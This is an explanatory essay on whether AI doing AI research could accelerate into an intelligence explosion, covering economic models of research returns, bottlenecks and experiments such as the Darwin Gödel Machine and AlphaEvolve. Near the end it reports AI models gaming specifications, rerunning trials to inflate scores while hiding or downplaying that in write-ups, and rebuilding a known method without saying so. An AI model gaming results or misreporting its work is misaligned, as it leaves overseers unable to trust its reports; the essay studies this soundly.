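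Individual companies improve less steadily than the frontier. On the version of the index in Kaplan's December post, OpenAI gained about 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3, while Anthropic's Sonnet models gained about 15 a year between versions 3.5 and 3.7. OpenAI trained reasoning models first, and other developers then copied it. The frontier is the best score from any company, so it can rise smoothly even when every company advances in jumps.

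*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on its internal version of the index has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. A speed-up at one company would affect the public frontier only once the company released the resulting models, and only if they were ahead of everyone else's.

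## Evidence from theory on when feedback accelerates

Capability measurements don't show whether the recent speed-up will sustain itself. A simple economic model of research reduces much of this question to one number, $r$, the returns to research. If AI does the research, each improvement takes less time than the last when $r$ is above 1 and more time when $r$ is below 1. Published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1, and most of the known obstacles to faster research would lower them. In theory, then, an intelligence explosion is possible but not certain.

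### The research model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it says that

$$g_A = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is software efficiency, the useful work AI does per unit of computing power, and $g_A$ is its growth rate. $L$ is research input, such as the number of researchers, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra researchers help. At $\lambda = 1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, while lower values account for duplicated work. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. At $\beta = 1$, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate unless research input rises.

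Suppose that both exponents are 1 and that the number of human researchers doubles every year. Efficiency then settles into doubling every year too, because the extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty. In general,

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_L = r\,g_L$$

where $g_L$ is the growth rate of research input. Steady growth in the number of researchers therefore produces exponential progress without any help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. With $r = 1$, hiring at that rate would by itself make efficiency grow 2.3-fold a year, not far below the threefold yearly gain that several researchers have estimated. If hiring stopped and $\beta$ were 1, efficiency would rise in a straight line, and each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

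### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI can do all the research. Whenever software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L = KA$, where $K$ is the computing power available for running them. The growth rate becomes

$$g_A = c\,K^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, then $r$ exceeds 1 and growth speeds up as efficiency rises, even with a fixed stock of chips. At $r = 1$ growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows down. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. With $\beta = 1$ and $r = 1.2$, this factor is $2^{-0.2} \approx 0.87$, so each doubling takes about 13% less time. With $r = 0.8$, it is $2^{0.2} \approx 1.15$, so each doubling takes about 15% longer.

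| | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 42 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 101 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |

The three cases differ by only a few months after two doublings, but by decades after twenty. They would be hard to tell apart from the first two years alone.

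The value of $r$ determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.5, $r$ is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last. Economists usually assume $\lambda$ is at most 1, so the table's right-hand column shows a sharper acceleration than most of them would expect from an $r$ of 1.2.

The model also covers only gains in efficiency, not in intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", since AI researchers become more numerous without becoming cleverer. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent.

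### Why the speed never becomes infinite

With $r = 1.2$, infinitely many of the doubling times in the table add up to only about 7.7 years, at which point efficiency is infinite. The equation stops being realistic before then. The fiftieth doubling, for example, would take about ten hours, which is far too short to train a large model.

The equation allows this because it treats every tiny improvement as feeding back into research immediately. In reality, researchers have to build each improvement into a new system, then train and test that system before it can help with the next improvement. Ord calls this delay the generation time and proves that efficiency can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every generation takes at least a day, for example, only finitely many fit into a year, and each raises efficiency by a finite amount.

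Growth could still be super-exponential for a while. Ord gives the example of growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, a pattern that would eventually outpace any exponential but never reach infinity. Ord thinks it plausible that growth starts out exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off near some limit of the hardware, algorithms or data. A finite limit on speed isn't very reassuring, because progress at ten times the human pace would already fit a decade of research into each year.

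### Yudkowsky and Chollet on returns

People disagreed about what history implies for $r$ in AI long before anyone tried to measure it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the central issue was the returns on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, just above the 1 needed to sustain the reaction, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same ratio on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The ratio therefore determines whether the reaction grows, and the delay largely determines how fast. In AI, $r$ and Ord's generation time play similar roles.

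Yudkowsky's case for high returns rests partly on human evolution, which didn't need exponentially more time for each large gain in intelligence. He also argues that an AI should grow much faster than we have because it could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and software, while people have never been able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. The second point is stronger because it explains why returns measured on human researchers might understate the returns for AI. Evolution is a poor guide to how hard it is to find the next algorithm, since natural selection works nothing like a research team. Yudkowsky said that we don't understand the space of possible algorithms well enough for precise predictions, and he sketched the opposite case, in which exponentially more effort yields only linear gains and self-improvement peters out.

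Chollet's main example in 2017 of a self-improving system that doesn't explode was science, whose discoveries give scientists better tools. He judged that scientific progress had been roughly linear, although the number of scientists and their resources had grown exponentially. Economic data support part of this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

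In the research model, this evidence shows that $\beta$ is well above zero, meaning that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that $r$ is below 1 for AI. Doubling software efficiency would double the number of AI researchers that can run on the same chips, whereas discoveries in physics don't create more physicists. Science has never had this kind of feedback, so its record can't settle what would happen with it. Chollet's example is better evidence that bottlenecks appear wherever one part of a system improves faster than the rest.

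### Estimates of r

If progress has been steady, researchers can estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency on a fixed set of tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms, 0.92 to 0.86, gives $r \approx 1.07$. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates:

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
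|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| AI on a fixed set of tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The range most favourable to an explosion is 1 to 4, from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing.

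All of these numbers are uncertain, especially the numerator, the yearly growth of efficiency. One of Tadepalli's sources estimates it at 9%, counting only methods that help equally at every scale, while Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of tenfold. Dividing each by the same growth in staff gives an $r$ of 0.1 for the first and 2.7 for the second.

The bottom half of the ratio isn't much better, because nobody has a good way to count research effort. The language-model estimate counts papers published in the field, which leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as the shortcut connections in language models, which came from computer vision. Staff numbers at AI companies leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. If that research matters, total effort has grown more slowly than staff numbers, and the true $r$ is higher. The two halves also often cover different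 periods. Tadepalli measures staff growth mostly since late 2022, but takes the main efficiency figure from April 2024 to November 2025.

Better data would still only cover periods when the number of researchers grew severalfold over a few years. An intelligence explosion would multiply that number by thousands or millions, and nobody has observed how research responds to such a large increase.

### Experiments need computing power

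AI researchers can't find out which ideas work just by thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90% of its R&D compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A simple way to include this is to let research input depend on both labour and compute:

$$R = \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

With these weights, 100 times as much labour on the same chips gives only $100^{0.55}$, or about 12.6 times, as much research input. The loop then accelerates only if $0.55r$ exceeds 1, so $r$ must be above about 1.8. Of the central estimates in the table, only the one for language models is high enough, with $0.55 \times 1.89 \approx 1.04$.

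Estimates based on staff numbers need a second correction because companies' computing power has grown even faster than their staff. If chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, combined research input grew about 2.7-fold a year. That lowers Tadepalli's estimate from 1.07 to 0.91, and multiplying by 0.55 lowers it to 0.5.

The weights matter a great deal and are uncertain. If a company spends efficiently, the weight on each input should equal its share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would raise the threshold for $r$ to 3. The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for missing compute, though it takes increasing amounts of labour to do so. If it can't, a fixed stock of chips eventually stops the acceleration whatever $r$ is. Whitfill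 and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute can replace each other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

Better algorithms might partly relieve this constraint, because they let the same chips run more experiments. If the compute needed for a useful experiment fell in proportion to gains in efficiency, effective compute would also grow with $A$, and the threshold would return to 1. That is plausible for small experiments, but much less so for tests that have to be as large as the biggest training runs.

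More capable AI can also increase computing power, by earning more money to buy chips and by helping to design and manufacture them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop alone about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated these loops together. In its model, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. The chip loops make acceleration more likely but probably slower, since factories take years to build.

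### Tasks that AI can't do

The research model so far assumes that AI can do all the work. In practice, some tasks still need people, and those tasks limit how much speeding up the others can help. A team that writes code a thousand times faster still has to wait for someone to decide which experiment is worth running.

Tadepalli works out how much research a team could do if AI labour were unlimited but AI could handle only a share $\alpha$ of the tasks. The ceiling, as a multiple of what the people could do without AI, is

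$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

$\sigma$ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another at all. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, taken from a model of the wider economy.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if $\sigma = 0$ | Ceiling if $\sigma = 0.61$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
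| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

If AI can automate only a fixed share of research, the acceleration eventually ends, but at 99% it might end so late that the limit hardly matters. The usual reply is that the share will rise. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli estimates the pace of automation from METR's time horizons, and calculates that each time the horizon doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

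This figure is probably too optimistic. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. But GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. At METR's 131-day doubling time, a little over a year of progress would take over 93% of the remaining human work. That is hard to believe when METR's researchers found that none of the tests models designed for them were useful. Deciding what to test can take a good researcher ten minutes, so the length of a task is a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

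An explosion could also turn into a short spurt if AI improves only some parts of a training system. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, AI improves one of two parts that each use half the compute. Even if that part became infinitely efficient, the whole system would only become twice as efficient. Some parts are also near their limits. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

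### Efficiency versus capability

Tadepalli's main contribution is to separate two kinds of progress that the simpler model combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of compute. The simpler model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and for the same reason doubts that huge numbers of weak AI researchers can replace a few strong ones.

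In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. For example, a company whose chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers gains at most that much labor, even if AI can do every task.

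Each kind of progress has its own returns, which must exceed 1 for feedback to accelerate. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both are uncertain. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the model omits two factors. Including the compute needed for experiments would lower the figure, and including AI with better research judgement than any person would probably raise it.

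In the model, learning the exact growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning the exact growth rate of the time horizon would remove almost none, because capability already improves fast enough in most of the draws. So even a perfect version of METR's chart would provide little information about the constraint most likely to prevent an explosion.

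### Shortages of data

AI companies now buy much of their best training data from human experts. Once AI is better at research than those experts, they will have no one left to buy better examples from. Tom Davidson replied to this objection in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He argues that the amount of data won't stop the feedback loop, because the loop depends on better software, which by definition gets the same ability from less data and compute, and because researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

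Davidson gives more weight to data quality. To improve beyond human level, AI would have to produce its own training examples, by thinking about a problem for a long time or by building difficult tasks whose answers it can check. New techniques would also lack the millions of tutorials, forum posts and programs from which today's models learned the old ones. A model might match human researchers at using current methods but fall behind them again when using methods it has just invented.

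Davidson expects both problems to slow an explosion but not to prevent it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. In the research model, they lower $c$ and leave $r$ unchanged. If every doubling took 50% longer, the thousandfold gain in the $r = 1.2$ column would take 8.7 years instead of 5.8, but each doubling would still take 13% less time than the last.

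The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If good data became harder to produce with every generation, say because checking the work required ever longer experiments, $\beta$ would rise and $r$ would fall. Davidson gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, but no measurements. He also accepts that the scarcity of recorded examples of good research judgement could delay the earlier stage, in which AI first learns to match human researchers.

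### Methods that work best at scale

Some training methods save more compute in bigger runs, so efficiency would grow more slowly if compute stopped growing. Tadepalli cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a scale-independent gain of only about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year. The $r$ of 0.1 comes from this smaller gain.

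That figure is too low for predicting an explosion, because an explosion would start with today's large training runs and new methods would work at that scale from the beginning. They would lose only the extra benefit that methods now gain as compute grows after their discovery.

In September 2026 Davidson wrote that this loss might halve $r$ and could very plausibly block an explosion, but by November he thought the effect was probably small. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably compare each new model with methods from only a few months or a year before, so compute has had little time to grow.

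Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with three times its 2025 compute. Its 2025 methods would have needed ten times the 2025 compute to match the result, so the measured efficiency gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company had kept compute at the 2025 level, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. That is about a quarter smaller on a logarithmic scale, so $r$ would also fall by about a quarter.

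Even a reduction of a quarter, rather than a half, matters when the estimates are so close to the threshold. It would lower Tadepalli's 1.07 to about 0.8. Davidson asks companies to publish how well their new methods work at the previous year's scale, which would replace the invented numbers with measured ones.

### Coordination

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development without causing explosive progress. He argues that friction will grow as companies add agents and compute, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. One researcher can get a lot out of three or four AI agents, and a few people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce the same ideas.

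Lambert compares this with Amdahl's law from computer design. If a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, ten workers finish it about five times as fast as one, and 10,000 workers only ten times as fast.

Lambert also argues that AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's loss, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. AutoML, software that automatically searches for better network designs, caused great excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job. He grants that language models will do more than AutoML did. He also expects people to keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

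The research model allows for some duplicated effort through $\lambda$, but sets no limit on how fast a large enough team can work. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a million times as many researchers would work a thousand times as fast and finish a year's progress in under nine hours. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test the changes in that order.

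Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a variable to the model for the technology of dividing up research and combining the results. If this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition on $r$ still applies. If it improves more slowly, an explosion may still happen but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research speeds up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely, even if $r$ is above 1.

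AI agents that do research should be easier to coordinate than people in some ways, because they can start with identical knowledge, share complete records of their experiments and skip years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, but not to remove the limit. He suggests measuring this limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when the extra agents mostly repeat work. Until someone does this well, Lambert's view of how much friction there is and the opposite view are both plausible guesses.

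### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

In the research model, speed is a poor sign of a feedback loop. With $r = 0.8$ and human staff growing 2.3-fold a year, efficiency doubles about once a year, but progress would not accelerate if AI took over the research. With $r = 1.2$ and very little computing power for AI researchers, progress leads to an explosion even though the first doubling might take three years and the second 2.6.

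Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this point more general. He borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, the average number of people each patient infects. His version for AI is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, and $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. Burtsev's $\sigma$, which is unrelated to Tadepalli's, is how much harder the remaining research has become. Improvements grow from one cycle to the next if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1.

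Suppose an improvement could make the next round of research 12% more productive, but the company uses only half of that gain, and the remaining problems are 10% harder. Then $\mathcal{R} = 0.5 \times 12/10 = 0.6$. If the company used all of the gain, $\mathcal{R}$ would be 1.2, crossing the threshold through better organisation, without any increase in the model's intelligence. People can also stay in the process, as long as they don't block too much of the gain.

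In this model, more money, chips or staff speed everything up but don't by themselves change $\mathcal{R}$, so rapid progress isn't enough to show a self-sustaining loop. A loop can also exist without rapid progress, because a system that has just crossed the threshold may amplify its gains too slowly for anyone to notice. Measuring $\mathcal{R}$ would require following improvements through several generations of models to see whether each improvement makes the next easier.

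The length of a generation limits the speed here too. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can double at most once every six months, however much computing power is added. As a research approach runs out of good ideas, $\sigma$ rises and pushes $\mathcal{R}$ back below the threshold of 1 until someone finds a new approach.

In Burtsev's simulations, even weak feedback can speed up progress. Without feedback, it takes 24 years to reach a milestone he labels AGI and 96 years to reach superintelligence. Feedback that always stays below the threshold shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. The strongest feedback he tried shortens them to 4.5 and just under 5 years. He chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour, so these times aren't forecasts.

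Companies may also cross the threshold together when none would alone. For example, two laboratories might each turn a gain of 1 into a further gain of 0.7 for itself and 0.4 for the other through published papers and shared tools. Each laboratory's own feedback is below 1, but together they turn every gain into a further gain that is 10% larger. A study of any single company could miss this feedback.

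Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining feedback loop. They calculate that about 15% more efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point. They assume that research effort and efficiency have grown at the same rate, so $r$ is 1 and 15% more research effort also raises the score by one point. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

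By this calculation, AI research in 2026 is some way below the threshold but moving towards it. But the threshold depends on $r$. With the language-model estimate of 1.89, it would be about 8%, and AI research would already have crossed it. With the chess estimate of 0.83, it would be almost 19%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They list many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

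## Evidence from experiments on AI doing AI research

Estimates of $r$ come mostly from the record of human researchers, but experiments can test directly whether AI can improve AI. Since 2025, researchers have asked AI systems to speed up programs, invent training methods and answer whole research questions. The systems have made large gains where a program could score each attempt quickly and reliably, but they have mostly failed where they had to invent something new or judge the quality of a result. Nobody has published a test of Good's full loop. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* calls such an experiment prohibitively expensive, so researchers test smaller parts of the loop.

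### A coding agent that rewrites its own code

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model its tools and instructions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves its own scaffold. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change its code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tries each change and measures the result.

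It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. Each round has three steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature for itself, and writes the feature into its own code.
3. The system tests the new version, and archives it if it can still edit code.

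After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent, but not as good as the leading commercial agents.

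The changes were sensible engineering. For example, the original editing tool could only show or replace a whole file, while later versions could show particular lines and replace particular strings. Later agents also attempted a task several times and had a model pick the best attempt. The model that wrote all these changes, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, as did the benchmarks and the rules for choosing which agents to modify.

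An ordinary search can find better agents without any self-improvement. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The full system, in which improved agents made the next changes, did better. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents, which is the step in Good's argument on a very small scale.

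A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. Progress was also uneven, and two of the versions leading to the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than the versions they were built from. A system that kept only its latest version did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

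Zhang and colleagues also put other models into the original scaffold and the best evolved one:

| Model | SWE-bench score, original scaffold | SWE-bench score, evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The evolved scaffold helped models that weren't used in the search, so its features weren't specific to one model. But the benefit ranged from 10 to 40 points depending on the model, which the Darwin Gödel Machine can't improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a future version rewrite its own training program, which would be much closer to what Good had in mind and far more expensive.

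### Improving a product and improving the improver

A system that keeps producing better agents need not be getting better at producing them. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November 2026, separate the two with the formula

$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k, \Phi_k)$$

Here $X_k$ is the thing being improved after $k$ rounds, such as a program or a model, and $\Phi_k$ is the feedback on it, such as test scores. $I_k$ is the improver, which proposes changes, evaluates them and decides which to keep. Recursive self-improvement requires the improver to get better too. If it stays the same, the process is repeated optimisation, however much $X_k$ improves.

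One way to test whether an improver has got better is to give its early and late versions the same starting program and the same budget. If the early version raises the program's score from 20 to 25 and the late version raises it from 20 to 32, the improver has got better. If the late version had instead started at 50 and reached 52, we couldn't tell, because the remaining gains might have been harder to find.

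In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent helps improve itself, but the rest of the system that improves it stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on a programming benchmark is better at modifying itself. This is plausible for changes to a scaffold but would be less so for research that involves more than programming.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a clearer case of a fixed improver working on a product. Its language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind (2025) used it to speed up a heavily used piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of the company's AI chips. According to Google Cloud, it found a better way to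 schedule jobs in data centres, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

These savings are useful for a company of Google's size. Because Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, the faster training code also creates a feedback loop, though a small and weak one. Making that piece of code 23% faster cut its running time by about 19%. If this shortened training by 1%, the code took up only about a twentieth of total training time, so even eliminating its running time entirely would have shortened training by about 5%. To keep the loop going, AlphaEvolve would have to find new savings elsewhere, and the published gains don't show that it got better at finding them.

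People also do a good deal of the work. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer has to supply expert instructions for the task, a first version of the code, and the evaluator before the search starts. The mathematicians and other experts studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering which goals and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

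### Speeding up small training programs

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes a test that Anthropic runs every time it releases a model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

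The models all did the same task, so their results can be compared. In less than a year, Claude went from doing somewhat worse than a skilled person given a working day to doing far better. But the figure of 52 is weak evidence of how fast real training could become because, as Anthropic points out, it depends heavily on how much waste the starting program contained. Engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code that trains a leading model, as the 1% gain in Gemini's training suggests. The gains in Anthropic's test also don't build on each other, since each new Claude starts from the same slow program.

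Public contests provide a harder starting point. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible, and each record builds on the previous ones. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a version scored by the number of training steps, with a baseline of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up other people's entries. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models. They chose better experiments, ran them more carefully, and interpreted noisy results better.

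None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, though people have in this contest. The agents' winning changes all resembled published ones. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* gives the human example of Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights, which alone cut the record by 21% in October 2024, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Contributors have labelled four recent improvements as AI-assisted, but the essay treats these as shallower than Muon.

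Automatic scoring also encourages cheating, so someone still has to check whether a record is real. In a CIFAR test, three leading models had to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one graphics chip as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 was the best at both the task and specification gaming, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

### A research project with a fixed score

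In April 2026, Anthropic published a more ambitious test, which *When AI builds itself* also describes. Its agents tried to work out how a weak model can train a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a gap that a method closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

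The floor is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. For example, if the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power over a combined 800 hours. They came up with the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other, which is a good deal more than tuning a program.

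The comparison favours the agents in one respect, because two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours in total, a tenth of the agents' hours. That matters little if the aim is to find out what a company can buy for $18,000. More seriously, the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents had found a method that scored very well, but the score was a proxy for what the researchers wanted. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

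### Choosing the next step

To test judgement, Anthropic reviewed real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic showed Claude models the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which had access to how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

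Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model was better than the researcher. In the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

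The two results together allow a rough estimate. If a share $x$ of a researcher's decisions are poor ones, a model that wins 64% of the time on those and 20% on the rest would win overall when

$$0.64x + 0.20(1-x) > 0.5$$

This requires $x$ to be above about 68%, so the model would make better decisions overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The model could still be a useful adviser to someone who can tell when its suggestion is better. The other weakness of the test is that Claude judged Claude's answers. The low score on the strong moments shows that the judge didn't automatically favor the model's answer, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias.

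### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one people had recently invented. The human method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had to beat a strong existing method using 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

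Owen reports that Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. Sol also seems to have copied the method from earlier work it knew about. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Scores vary by chance between runs. If they typically vary by one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even when the method does nothing. Both models recognized in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

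False reports of improvement are a problem for any plan to hand research over to AI. People save less time if they have to check every result by hand, and an AI research loop without people would build on improvements that don't exist.

The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. This suggests that the models had trouble getting a known idea to work, as well as coming up with new ones.

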